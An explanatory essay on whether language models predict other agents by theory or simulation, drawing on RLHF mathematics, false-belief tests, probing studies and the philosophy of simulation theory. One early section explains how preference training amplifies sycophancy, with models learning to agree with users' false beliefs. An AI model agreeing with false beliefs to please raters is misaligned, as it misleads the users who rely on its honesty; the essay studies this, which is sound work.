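# How language models model other agents, including biased and irrational ones

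## What does it mean for a language model to model another agent?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. People write most of that text, and much of it describes what other people think, want and do, so predicting it often means predicting somebody: the author, a character in a story, the user on the other side of a chat, an opponent in a game, or the person who will grade the answer. Researchers disagree about how language models make these predictions. A model might apply general knowledge about how people behave, or it might run its own processing as though it were the person. The difference matters most when the model is predicting people who reason badly, because a method that works for sensible people may fail for somebody who is confused, prejudiced or facing a problem too hard for them.

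### Why training favours predicting people

Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to make the next prediction more accurate. The result is a "base model", which computes p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next word or word fragment given everything that came before.

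Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that good prediction requires modelling people, even though people are not part of this objective. They give a story that a base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he writes a lukewarm reference. In their view, a model has to take account of David's ambition and Linda's ignorance of it to continue such a story well. "Requires" may be too strong, since a weaker predictor could predict some of the story from how office stories usually go.

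Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes the argument in general terms. A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces an utterance. The training data contain only the utterance, but the beliefs and desires shape the whole document, so a model that infers them from the first sentence will predict the second better. To predict how a text continues after the false and presumably rare claim that rutabagas are sentient, for example, a model needs some idea of what else an author who believes that would believe. Pre-training therefore favours modelling both mistaken and well-informed authors. Andreas concedes that this account is simplified, since some training text comes from automated processes with no intention behind them.

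Post-training, the second stage, turns the text predictor into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the effect with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors and executive orders, along with fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Developers make this change partly by training the model further on well-formed answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

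The scores often come indirectly from people. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) sets out the standard mathematics. The reward model gives each answer y a score r(y) such that the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is F(r(y) − r(y′)), where F is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. An idealised version of the training then multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(β·r(y)) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where β sets how strongly the training favours high-scoring answers.

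Training can pass a rater's failing on to the model. For example, when a user states a false belief, the model can either agree or correct it. If raters prefer the agreeing reply 73% of the time, its score is about 1 higher than the correcting reply's. With β at 1, a base model that agreed in 30% of cases will agree in about 54% after training. A base model that agreed in only 1% of cases will still agree in less than 3%, which fits Shapira and colleagues' point that the effect almost vanishes where the base model is already confident.

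*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human preferences and finds that the preferred answers are only somewhat more validating on average, that ties are common, and that the widest margins often occur where agreement is appropriate. Some rewards don't depend on human preferences at all. For mathematics or code, a proof checker or a set of tests can score the answer, so the useful prediction is whether the answer will pass.

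In each case, training rewards answers that the scorer will favour, and a model of the scorer would help the network find them. This doesn't show that the network contains such a model, since a habit of always agreeing would earn some of the same reward.

### Predicting, representing and simulating

Suppose a person may take $5 for certain or a half chance of $12, with nothing otherwise. Which will the person take?

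An observer could predict the person's choice by recalling what people usually do with such offers. The observer could also apply a theory of choice: people weigh prizes against the chances of winning them, many dislike risk, and this person seems cautious. Or the observer could imagine facing the offer with the other person's needs and information, make the decision, and attribute it to the other person. All three methods may give the same answer, but they differ when the case is unusual. If the person needs exactly $12 for the last train home, recall helps only if the observer remembers similar cases. A theory can include catching the train as another want, and an observer who imagines the situation feels the need for the ticket.

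Predicting, representing and simulating a person are different things. A language model *predicts* a person's choice if its output matches what the person does, which a table of past choices could also do. It *represents* the person's mental states if it has internal states that vary with what the person believes or wants, and its prediction depends on those states. It *simulates* the person if it reaches its prediction by running, on pretend inputs, the same mechanism that would produce its own choice. A model could represent a person's dislike of risk in great detail and still predict the choice by applying a theory of how such people choose, without simulating the person.

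The routes correspond to psychologists' proposals about people. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) list three: inferring mental states from a theory of how minds drive actions, simulating others through one's own decision-making, and mapping visible features directly to mental states. Philosophers call the first two theory-theory and simulation theory.

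Researchers also use the word "simulation" more loosely when writing about language models. Andreas calls it agent simulation when a model infers an author's likely intentions and continues the text accordingly, and Marks and colleagues write of models simulating characters. Neither use implies that the model predicts others with the machinery it uses for its own decisions. For a base model, it is unclear what would count as its own decision. Andreas points out that a network trained on authors who contradict each other has no reason to hold a single belief of its own on the disputed point. After post-training, the decisions of the assistant character in whose name the model answers could count as the model's own. Researchers can ask the assistant whether it would take the $5, ask it what a given stranger would take, and then investigate whether the two answers share a mechanism.

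Recall alone can predict choices better than one might expect, given enough data. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews attempts to predict human choices between gambles much like this one. In a 2015 competition that supplied 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models built by psychologists and economists tended to beat general-purpose machine learning. Later researchers collected choices on more than 10,000 pairs, and on the full set a neural network with no built-in psychology outperformed every existing theory. A mixture of the classic theories did as well as the network and needed far less data to reach a high level of accuracy. A language model has been trained on a vast number of descriptions of human choices, so accurate predictions in familiar cases are weak evidence that it uses anything like a theory or a simulation.

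### Forward and inverse models

Ho and Griffiths also draw a distinction that applies to all three methods. A *forward model* predicts what an agent will do from its beliefs and goals, and an *inverse model* infers those beliefs and goals from what the agent did. Predicting that a cautious person will take the $5 is forward modelling, while inferring that someone is cautious because they took the $5 is inverse modelling.

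The usual way to build an inverse model is to put a forward model inside it. One considers various states of mind, asks how likely each would have been to produce the observed action, and weighs the answer by how plausible that state was to begin with:

P(state of mind | action) ∝ P(action | state of mind) × P(state of mind)

Any fault in the forward model therefore carries over to the inverse model. An observer who assumes that everyone chooses perfectly given their beliefs and wants will attribute every strange choice to a strange belief or want, never to a mistake in choosing. Continuing a text seems to require both inferring what sort of person wrote the existing sentences (the inverse direction) and predicting what such a person would write next (the forward direction).

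### Ignorance, random error, bias and limited skill

"Choosing badly" covers several different conditions. We need a standard to tell them apart, so we'll assume the person wants as much money as possible on average. The gamble, which pays $6 on average, is then the better option.

| Shortfall | What goes wrong | In the choice between $5 and the gamble | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The person lacks a relevant fact or believes a false one | Thinks that the prize is $8, and so takes the $5 | The missing fact |
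| Random error | The choice varies by chance around the better option | Usually takes the gamble, sometimes presses the wrong button | More care |
| Bias | Judgement leans the same way every time | Gives certain money extra weight, and keeps taking the $5 | A correction for that particular lean |
| Limited skill | The person cannot carry out the reasoning | Cannot work out what a half chance of $12 is worth, and so settles for the $5 | Practice, time or a calculator |

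A single choice of $5 is consistent with every row, and also with a correct decision by someone who dislikes risk and was never trying to maximise average winnings. Only further observations can distinguish these cases, such as whether the person changes their choice after learning the true prize, or whether their lapses are mostly in one direction.

Ignorance is the easiest of the four to model, because an ignorant person's reasoning can still be sound. Andreas gives an example from a GPT-3 model, in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model had Pat predict that the two would fall at the same rate. When the prompt described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then generated an explanation of why this was incorrect. The model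 kept Pat's belief separate from the physics, but it only had to change what Pat knew. Simulating bias requires changing how the imagined person reasons, which a model may be unable to do if it can change only what that person knows.

Bias and limited skill are less distinct than they appear in the table. Ho and Griffiths describe a research programme, resource rationality, that treats many biases as sensible ways for a mind with limited computing power to save effort. For instance, a person who can imagine only a few outcomes of a gamble gets steadier estimates of its value by concentrating on the extreme ones, but this consistently distorts the estimates. On this view, the distortion is a bias relative to perfect choice, but it results from using limited computing power well.

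### The false-belief task

Psychologists have a standard test of whether someone can distinguish another person's belief from the facts. In Hu and colleagues' version, Sally puts a sandwich on the table and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it under the couch. The question is where Sally will look when she comes back, and the right answer is the table. A child who says "under the couch" has made an egocentric error, attributing to Sally what only the child and Anne know.

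Researchers soon put such stories to language models. Hu and colleagues cite a study by Kosinski in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved 75% of its false-belief tasks, about the level of six-year-old children. Other researchers then altered the stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and models correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. When the researchers made the bag transparent, models that had passed before still gave that answer, although Sam could now see the popcorn. People also do worse on the altered stories, though their performance drops less than the models' did. A failure may reflect a weak grasp of minds, a weak grasp of transparency, or the extra load of a longer story.

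Successes are just as hard to interpret. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom without Anne's knowledge, a model can correctly say that Anne will look in the kitchen merely because forks are usually in kitchens. Hu and colleagues give the example of a lookup table that returns the right product for every pair of numbers anyone has tried, but does not multiply. They conclude that matching people's answers is different from matching their computations, and that much of the disagreement over whether language models have a "theory of mind" comes from conflating the two.

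The tests also make it fairly obvious that they are about minds, which ordinary conversation seldom does. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) argues that mindreading involves deciding whether another mind needs modelling, and how deeply, before reasoning about what it contains. The researchers took two demanding sets of false-belief questions and asked models only what depth each question called for, such as a belief or a belief about somebody else's belief. GPT-4o was nearly perfect. A high score on the tests is therefore weak evidence that a model would consider Sally's point of view unprompted.

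### Probes and interventions

Different methods can produce the same answers, so researchers also look inside the network. They train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict some property, such as an author's belief, from the network's internal activity. In an *intervention*, they change that activity to see whether the output changes too.

Andreas demonstrates both on a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and lists ten propositions that author believes. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles, without labelling the authors. A probe on the network's activity at the fifth token of an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy on new articles. He then intervened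 by setting the network's starting state to its average over articles by A-believers, and the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

Andreas recounts an experiment that showed the same pattern with real text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found a single unit whose activity predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Forcing that unit to its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

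A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form a simple classifier can extract, but the network may not use it. The intervention shows that the network does use it, because changing the internal state changes the output. Together, the two methods provide good evidence that the network represents a property, at least for properties as simple as these.

These results don't settle whether the model simulates the reviewer. A network that reasons from a theory of reviewers would also contain a state for the reviewer's attitude, and changing that state would also change the review. To test whether the model reuses its own decision-making to predict other people's, an experimenter would have to find the machinery behind the model's own choice between $5 and the gamble, disturb it, and check whether the model's predictions of other people's choices shift in the same way. The experiment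 would also need a control, because the disturbance might just damage the network's arithmetic, which the network would need whether it used a theory or a simulation.

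## Which simulation mechanisms do theories of mind propose?

Modern simulation theory dates from 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed that people understand one another mainly by using their own minds as models of other minds. Gordon's *Folk psychology as simulation* (1986) and Heal's *Replication and Functionalism* (2003, first published in 1986) both argued against theory-theory, the view that we understand people by applying a body of knowledge about how minds work.

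### The view they opposed

Theory-theorists hold that everyone has a stock of general principles linking what people perceive, believe and want to what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), whose 2017 revision Gordon co-wrote, gives the "law of the practical syllogism" as an example:

If S wants outcome G and believes that doing A will bring it about, then, other things being equal, S will decide to do A.

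Suppose we know that a neighbour wants the *New York Times* and believes that the corner shop sells it. We can use the law to predict that she will decide to go to the shop, without wanting a newspaper ourselves or imagining that we want one.

Few people could state this law, but theory-theorists say our knowledge of it is tacit. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, compares it to knowledge of grammar, since speakers can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical even though most could not state the rules. Some theory-theorists think children build up this knowledge as scientists do, by forming and revising hypotheses, while others think much of it is innate. Stich and Nichols, in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, allow that it may be mistaken, so a theory-theorist can explain a bad prediction by a false principle.

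Heal disliked the standpoint towards other people that comes with what she calls the functional strategy. In this strategy, we look at people as we look at stars or clouds, as complicated objects whose insides we can't see and have to guess at. She thought it much more plausible that we use a replicative strategy, reproducing the other person's thinking in ourselves.

Gordon began with how we predict our own behaviour. In a passage that Davies quotes, Gordon imagines a single change to the actual world, the sound of footsteps from the basement, and asks himself what to do now. His answer depends on the pretended sound and on his actual beliefs and feelings, such as that footsteps would be unlikely without an intruder and that an intruder would be awful. He doesn't consult any law about what people do when they hear footsteps. He predicts other people's behaviour in the same way, adjusting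 for relevant differences between them and himself.

The main attraction of simulation is that people who can make decisions already have a working example of a decision-maker, so they don't need to store a theory of one as well. Stich and Nichols, who defend theory-theory, illustrated the contrast with an aeroplane. We can predict how it will behave in certain weather by calculating from aerodynamic theory, or we can build a model and test it. Someone simulating other people doesn't need to build a model, because her own mind serves as one.

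Alvin Goldman, another early defender of simulation, also argued that philosophers should be better at stating the supposed laws if we use them all the time, and that four-year-olds hardly seem sophisticated enough to know them. Davies points out that all these objections apply equally to grammar, where few people think they refute tacit knowledge. The argument from economy is better, though it gives us a reason to expect simulation without showing that it happens.

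### Resemblance and reuse

Simulation theorists have disagreed about how to define "simulation", and anyone looking for it needs a definition first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the dispute with an example in which Lisa looks at a yellow banana while someone else imagines one.

Goldman added a requirement to the definition of simulation: the simulating state must have resemblance to the other state as one of its functions. Resemblance alone is too weak a condition because it is symmetric. When someone pictures a banana and Lisa sees one, the picturing seems to simulate the seeing because the two states resemble each other, but by that standard Lisa would also be simulating the other person's mental image just by looking at her banana, which is absurd. Goldman's requirement rules this out because visual imagery plausibly has the function of resembling sight, and sight doesn't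 have the function of resembling imagery.

Susan Hurley objected that the repaired definition still fails to exclude theory-theory. If Rosanna knew enough about vision, she could reason her way to an accurate image of a banana without using her visual system. Her image would resemble Lisa's experience and have the function of doing so, but it would come from a theory. Hurley concluded that reuse is essential. A state counts as a simulation if it comes from a mechanism operating outside its main function, and the same kind of mechanism produces the original state when performing its main function. Visualising, for example, reuses the visual system, whose main function is seeing.

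Goldman also had a counterexample to the view that reusing a mental system is enough for simulation. If someone visualises the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana, they reuse the visual system, but their mental image of the bridge doesn't simulate her seeing the banana.

The natural response is to require both resemblance and reuse. A mental state M* then simulates a mental state M if and only if M* resembles M in significant respects and the same type of mechanism produces both states, M in its normal use and M* when it is reused. The significant respects might include what the state is about, what it leads to, how it feels and its basis in the brain.

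| What the other person does | Resembles Lisa's seeing | Reuses the visual system | Simulates Lisa's seeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visualises a yellow banana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works out an image of a banana from a theory of vision | Yes | No | No |
| Visualises the Golden Gate Bridge | No | Yes | No |

Heal thinks that a definition of simulation should not mention mechanisms. If people had one mechanism for real decisions and a second, working on exactly the same principles, for imagined ones, she argues, it would be strange to conclude that nobody ever simulated a decision. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft reply that two mechanisms would be wasteful, and that separate mechanisms would make it hard to explain why imagined decisions draw on real beliefs. In Gordon's footsteps example, for instance, he combines a pretended noise with his real beliefs about intruders. Whether or not Heal's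 second mechanism counts as simulation, it would make a practical difference, because an injury to the first could impair a person's own decisions but leave her predictions of other people's decisions intact.

The combined definition doesn't mention other people either, so someone who pictures a banana for fun satisfies it. Simulation theorists therefore have to show both that simulation occurs and that we use it to read minds.

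### Deciding in imagination

Frank is standing outside the Central Café. He wants a beer and believes that the café sells beer. His decision-making mechanism takes in the want and the belief and produces a decision to enter, and he goes in. Now suppose that an observer who is somewhere else, and isn't thirsty, wants to predict what Frank will do. Simulation theorists think it goes like this:

1. The observer imagines wanting a beer and believing that the café in front of her sells beer.
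2. She feeds these imagined states into her own decision-making mechanism, which runs "off-line", disconnected from action.
3. The mechanism produces an imagined decision to enter. She stays where she is.
4. She attributes the decision to Frank.

In a passage that Davies quotes, Goldman gives the conditions for simulation to work. The observer must start from the same states as Frank, or relevantly similar ones, and then go through the same process, or a relevantly similar one. If both conditions hold, she will reach the same result as he does, even if she knows nothing about how the process works. She can therefore go wrong by misjudging what Frank wants or believes, or, even if she judges that correctly, because her mind works differently from his.

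The evidence for this sort of reuse is strongest for visual imagery. Visualising activates some of the brain areas that we use to see. Some patients with brain damage fail to notice the left half of what is in front of them and also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. This is stronger evidence than the overlap in brain areas, because one injury has impaired both abilities in the same way.

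Resemblance and reuse are harder to establish for beliefs and decisions. Currie and Ravenscroft point out that imagined beliefs lead to the same conclusions as real ones. Someone who imagines that Rome is in France, and knows that people in France speak French, will conclude that in the imagined story people in Rome speak French. This is good evidence of resemblance, but the same person could have reached that conclusion from a theory of how people reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that direct evidence of reuse is scarce and relies instead on an evolutionary argument. Mechanisms take resources to build and maintain, so natural selection may well have put the belief-forming mechanism to a second use. The argument for reuse in decision-making, which matters most for predicting behaviour, therefore rests largely on plausibility.

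### Mirroring

Goldman calls the imaginative kind of simulation "high-level". It is usually conscious and voluntary. He thinks there is also a "low-level" kind, which happens automatically, usually without our awareness, when we see another person act or show an emotion.

Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues in Parma discovered mirror neurons by accident while recording from single neurons in the premotor cortex of macaque monkeys. Some neurons that fired when a monkey grasped an object also fired between trials, when the monkey sat still and watched an experimenter set out the next object. Later work suggested that the human brain has similar mechanisms for actions, disgust, pain and touch.

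In 2003, Wicker and colleagues scanned participants' brains while they watched videos of disgusted faces and while they inhaled foul smells. The left anterior insula responded preferentially in both conditions. Simulation theorists interpret this as reuse of the disgust mechanism. On their account, the mechanism presumably evolved to protect us from things like spoiled food, and seeing a disgusted face activates it for a second purpose, perhaps so that we learn from other people what not to eat. They hold that the resulting state resembles ordinary disgust in its basis in the brain and, when it is conscious, in how it feels.

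Finding that the same brain region is active when people feel disgust and when they see it in others is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than finding that one injury impairs both feeling and recognising an emotion, since one region may contain several mechanisms. The scans also don't show whether the activity helps anyone recognise disgust. Critics of mirror neurons similarly question whether mirroring helps anyone understand actions. Pierre Jacob proposes that an observer first works out a person's intention by other means, and that mirroring then only predicts the person's next movement. According to the encyclopedia's 2017 revision, nobody had tested whether disrupting the monkeys' mirror circuit impairs their understanding of actions, and studies of people with damage to the corresponding mechanism were inconclusive. Rizzolatti and Corrado Sinigaglia answer that the critics have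 misunderstood both the findings and the role that simulation theory gives to mirroring.

Goldman thinks emotions make a better case for simulation than actions do. He and Chandra Sripada collected examples of people who had lost the ability to feel an emotion and also had trouble recognising it in faces. Luca Barlassina later examined Huntington's disease, which damages the disgust mechanism, among other things. Patients have difficulty feeling disgust and seeing it in faces, even though their perception is intact and they still know what disgust is. If we recognised disgust by applying that knowledge, they should be able to see it in faces. But they can still recognise disgust from other visual cues, so they must have another way to recognise it. Barlassina concludes that we use both simulation and theory.

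### From a simulated state to a thought about someone else

Goldman describes three stages by which Lisa comes to judge that John is disgusted. First, she sees his face and undergoes a simulated disgust. She then introspects, which for Goldman means detecting her own state directly, somewhat as one perceives an object, and classifies the state as disgust. Finally, she judges that John is disgusted. Only this judgement counts as mindreading on Goldman's account, and it requires Lisa to have the concept of disgust and to be able to recognise disgust in herself.

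Gordon thinks that we can attribute beliefs to other people without introspection. Suppose that Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television, and we want to know whether he believes that Fido enjoys watching television. On Goldman's account, we imagine believing what Tom believes, use our own reasoning to draw a conclusion, notice by introspection that the conclusion is a belief, and attribute it to Tom. On Gordon's account, we become Tom in imagination, as an actor becomes a character, so that "I" refers to Tom. We then ask whether Fido enjoys watching television. From Tom's point of view he does, so we conclude that Tom believes it.

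Gordon takes his ascent routine from a remark by Gareth Evans about how we know our own beliefs. If someone asks whether I believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield, I think about the two cities and don't inspect my mind. Gordon extends the method to other people by having us think about the world as it is for them. He also holds that becoming another person in imagination usually *is* a way of representing their state of mind, with no further judgement required. Goldman, Heal and others object that echoing someone's disgust is plainly different from judging that they are disgusted. Gordon answers that we can represent another person's state without making a judgement about it.

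Peter Carruthers objects to both Goldman's introspective account and Gordon's ascent routine. If reading other minds depended on introspection, as Goldman says, we should find creatures or patients who can introspect but can't read minds, and Carruthers says there are none. The ascent routine avoids that problem but seems to work only for beliefs. We can find out whether Tom believes something by asking whether it is true, but there seems to be no similar question we could ask about the world to find out whether he intends or fears it. Davies adds that someone who mechanically puts "I believe that" in front of her assertions hasn't grasped that a belief can be false. Gordon accepts this and distinguishes ascriptions made with understanding from those made without it.

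These gaps are serious, but they concern what happens to a simulated state once the simulator has it. Goldman and Gordon agree that, in the case of Tom and Fido, we reach the conclusion through our own reasoning.

### Adjusting for other people, and failing to

The simplest way to simulate somebody is to assume they are just like oneself in every respect that matters. Gordon calls this "total projection". It often works because people dealing with each other usually share much the same situation and knowledge.

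When imagining ourselves in another person's place doesn't work, we can adjust for their situation or for the person. Suppose an acquaintance is about to vote, and candidate A seems to us the obvious choice. If we just imagine ourselves in the polling booth, we predict our own vote. To adjust for her, we recall things she has said, and perhaps how she dresses and what she does for fun. We use these to imagine being her, as an actor would with a part, and then imagine voting. In that role, we may well choose candidate B.

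To simulate someone else, we have to keep our own beliefs and desires out of the process. Simulation theorists expect this to be difficult, because those beliefs and desires are already present and tend to influence the result. The theory therefore predicts that when we misjudge people, we will often attribute to them what we would think or feel in their place. Psychologists do find such egocentric errors. In the "curse of knowledge", for example, people assume that others know what they themselves know. Shaun Gallagher objected that, because people differ so much, a simulator will end up understanding only herself in the other person's situation. Simulation theorists reply that this does happen, and that its frequency supports their theory.

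Young children seem to make an error of this kind on false-belief tasks like the story of Sally's sandwich. In a 1983 study by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, five-year-olds answered correctly, but children between three and four expected the character to look where the children knew the object was. A simulation theorist will say that these children can't yet pretend to be somebody whose knowledge differs from their own, while a theory-theorist will say that their theory of mind doesn't yet include a proper notion of belief. Davies thinks that both explanations are acceptable and that the task can't show which is right.

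Two further findings look worse for simulation theory. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman reviewed evidence that children who fail these tasks also get their own earlier false beliefs wrong. Paul Harris plausibly replied that children must set aside what they believe now to recall a belief they have given up, just as they must to predict somebody else. But the same children can correctly report what they used to want or see. Simulation theory doesn't seem to explain why a present belief should be so much harder to set aside than a present desire, whereas theory-theorists can say that belief is a more complicated concept that children master later.

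The other finding comes from Perner and Deborrah Howes, who told children a similar story about a boy called John. Many children knew where John thought his chocolates were, but predicted he would say no if asked whether he knew where they were. A child who had put herself in John's position should expect him to say yes. Davies suspects the wording of the question. It asked the children to imagine going to the park and talking to John, which may have stopped them from imagining *being* John. Nobody had asked the obvious comparison question, what John would say if someone asked him where the chocolates were.

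Egocentric errors give simulation theory moderate support because it predicts their direction without any special assumption. Theory-theorists can make the same prediction, but they have to add the assumption that our tacit theory contains a rough principle that other people know what we know.

### Does simulation collapse into theory?

Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that simulation is a way of using a theory. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and ask what I will do when the wind blows, my answer will depend on what I know about physics. Dennett saw no reason why pretending to have your beliefs should be different. In both cases I need knowledge of the thing I'm imitating, and that knowledge must be something like a theory.

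Heal and Goldman replied that a person is much more like another person than like a bridge. I have to know how bridges behave to imitate one, because nothing in me behaves that way, but I can imitate your reasoning simply by reasoning myself. Frank Jackson answered in 1999 that I must then be assuming that you are like me, and that this assumption comes from a general principle, such as that human beings are psychologically similar. That principle is a piece of theory, so imitating your reasoning would still depend on theory.

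Simulation theorists can reply to Jackson that my simulation of another person works because we are alike, whether or not I know that we are. This seems right for total projection, but it is less convincing once the simulator begins to adjust. In the voting case, we had to decide that our acquaintance's habits bore on her politics, and it is hard to see how we could do that without some general beliefs about people. Gordon would say that we imagine having the habits and see what follows, but we still have to know which habits to imagine.

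Davies develops a subtler version of the argument, using an account of what it is to know a theory tacitly. On the account he favours, a person tacitly knows a theory if each of its principles corresponds to a component inside her that plays the same part in causing her conclusions as the principle plays in proving them. Suppose that simulating someone means imagining "I believe that it is raining" and "I want to stay dry", and arriving at "I intend to take an umbrella". A mechanism that does this could match a psychological theory step for step, and then the simulator would count as knowing the theory. Davies replies that the simulator just imagines that it is raining, rather than imagining that she believes it is. Her thoughts are then about the weather, and a mechanism that moves from one thought about the weather to another doesn't amount to a theory of minds.

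Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, doubts that this is enough. A simulator starts with one thought about someone else's mind and ends with another, whatever process connects them. Heal imagines unhooking her own heart, feeding it pretend inputs, and using it to predict how fast another person's heart will beat after three flights of stairs. Her predictions would depend on the size and layout of her heart and the resilience of its muscle, just as they would depend on the axioms of a theory of hearts if she used one. By the definition above, she would have a tacit theory of the heart just because she had a heart she could use this way. A definition of "theory" that broad would leave simulation theorists and theory theorists with nothing to disagree about.

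Stich and Nichols preserve the dispute between theory-theory and simulation theory by saying that theory-theory is true only if we predict other people from information stored outside the system we use for our own practical reasoning. Heal sees little philosophical importance in this distinction. Psychologists could, however, test it in principle by checking whether whatever changes a person's own decisions also changes her predictions of other people's decisions.

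Heal would rather ask how our abilities are related than talk about mechanisms. She thinks that the ability to think about people's thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about whatever those thoughts are about. To work out what a doctor will conclude from a set of symptoms, we have to think about the symptoms. Heal grants that we know some generalities, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to actions. But she doubts that anyone has a theory that predicts what a particular set of beliefs will lead to, given a particular desire. Such a theory would have to cover how people draw on background knowledge and recognise exceptions, and researchers who have tried to write explicit theories of inference have had great trouble with both. Heal's argument seems to be the best one for simulation, because it rests on what a prediction requires and doesn't depend on the brain being economical.

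### Hybrid accounts

Hardly anyone now defends pure simulation or pure theory. If we know that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, we can infer that he is happy without simulating anything. But the rule has exceptions. If Jimmy has been searching for the ten-dollar note he dropped, finding a single dollar may only remind him of the loss. We see this at once, although we probably never learned a rule about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we do so by putting ourselves in Jimmy's place. If so, we may be simulating even when we seem to be just following a rule.

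Hybrid accounts differ over whether tacit theory or simulation is more central. Nichols and Stich treat tacit theory as central and simulation as a supplement, as do George Botterill and Carruthers. Goldman, Heal, and Currie and Ravenscroft treat simulation as central. In Heal's account, theory supplies our general notions of belief and desire, and simulation is restricted to rational processes.

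It is not clear how to determine how much of mindreading is simulation. Goldman says that mindreading is "often" simulation-based and declines to say how often. Currie and Ravenscroft suggest a better measure, which is how badly people read minds when they have lost the ability to simulate. But simulation theorists have never said how large an impairment their view predicts, so we can't yet answer the question even with that test.

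### Gordon's restatement

Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, rebuilds his view around "inverse planning", a proposal from the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum. They suggested that we understand actions through an inverse model, which infers a person's goals using a forward model of planning. They treat the forward model as a theory of how people plan. Gordon thinks it is our own planning system, which we run on one possible goal after another until it produces the action we saw.

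Baker and colleagues acknowledge that Gordon's version would fit their data as well as theirs does. Gordon therefore relies on economy again, and on some evidence about movement. Watching someone else's action can interfere with one's own, especially if the watched action has a visible goal. This suggests that planning one's own actions and interpreting other people's compete for the same resources in the brain. The evidence is indirect, and it comes from simple movements, which are very different from decisions about whom to vote for.

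In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World* (2021), Gordon proposes that when we use our own planning system to interpret someone else, we keep our own beliefs and wants and change only what we have to. He compares this to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the one before and stores only the differences. Suppose we see a puddle in a stranger's path. Clearing out all our beliefs and wants before interpreting her would lose the very good guess that she sees the puddle and wants to keep her feet dry, but keeping all of them would leave no room for any difference between her and us.

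By default, the planning system works from the fact that there is a puddle in the path, without marking it as something that we believe or that the stranger believes. Gordon calls this "agent-neutral coding". It requires neither the introspection Goldman proposes nor an inference from ourselves to the other person, since the same fact was available from the start for planning on either person's behalf. Suppose the stranger is looking at her phone and walks into the puddle. To make sense of this, we disconnect the puddle from the planning we do on her behalf, and so treat her as ignorant of it. To model a false belief, we must also add a pretended fact. If someone's treasure has been moved while she was away, we disconnect the move and add the pretended fact that the treasure is still where she left it.

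Treating someone as knowing a fact takes no steps, because we just leave the fact connected. Gordon uses this to explain a pattern that Phillips and colleagues reported in 2021: some non-human primates, young children and people with certain cognitive impairments can attribute knowledge but not belief, and none show the reverse.

Saxe agrees with Gordon that most everyday explanations of action start from shared facts and mention beliefs only as a correction, so theory-theorists can adopt this starting point too. Gordon replies that they would have to add it to their theory as a separate assumption, while on his view it follows from using one system for both jobs. This is the same argument as the one about egocentric errors, and it is about as strong.

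Gordon admits that his default suits small groups whose members share a way of life, and that people from very different cultures would need extensive corrections to understand each other. The corrections he works out in detail all change the inputs to the planning system, such as which facts a person has or where she is standing, and leave the simulator's own way of planning unchanged.

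## Can simulation predict irrational thinking, or only rational thinking?

Gordon's corrections are enough when the other person reasons the same way as the simulator but from different information, but they may not be when the other person reasons badly. Heal accepts this limit and leaves such cases to theory. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols object that people share many quirks of judgement, so if they predicted each other by simulation, they should predict those quirks correctly, and often they don't.

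### Heal's restriction

Frank wants a beer and believes that the Central Café sells it, so we can simulate his decision to go in. But if he has taken a drug, we can't predict his state of mind by imagining that we have taken it too, because the drug affects him chemically, without giving him reasons. We need to know what it does to people. We could find out by taking some ourselves, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this wouldn't count as mental simulation.

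Heal uses this contrast to set the limits of simulation. The process has to start and end with states that are about something, such as the belief about the café, rather than something like a dose of a drug. The step between them also has to be rationally intelligible, so that the first state makes sense of the second. If either condition fails, Heal sees no reason to think we can simulate the process. A bias seems to fail the second condition. Someone who thinks a coin is "due" to land tails after five heads moves from one belief to another, but the first belief is no reason for the second. Most of us find that thought tempting even if we know better, so how much the restriction excludes depends on how strictly we read "intelligible".

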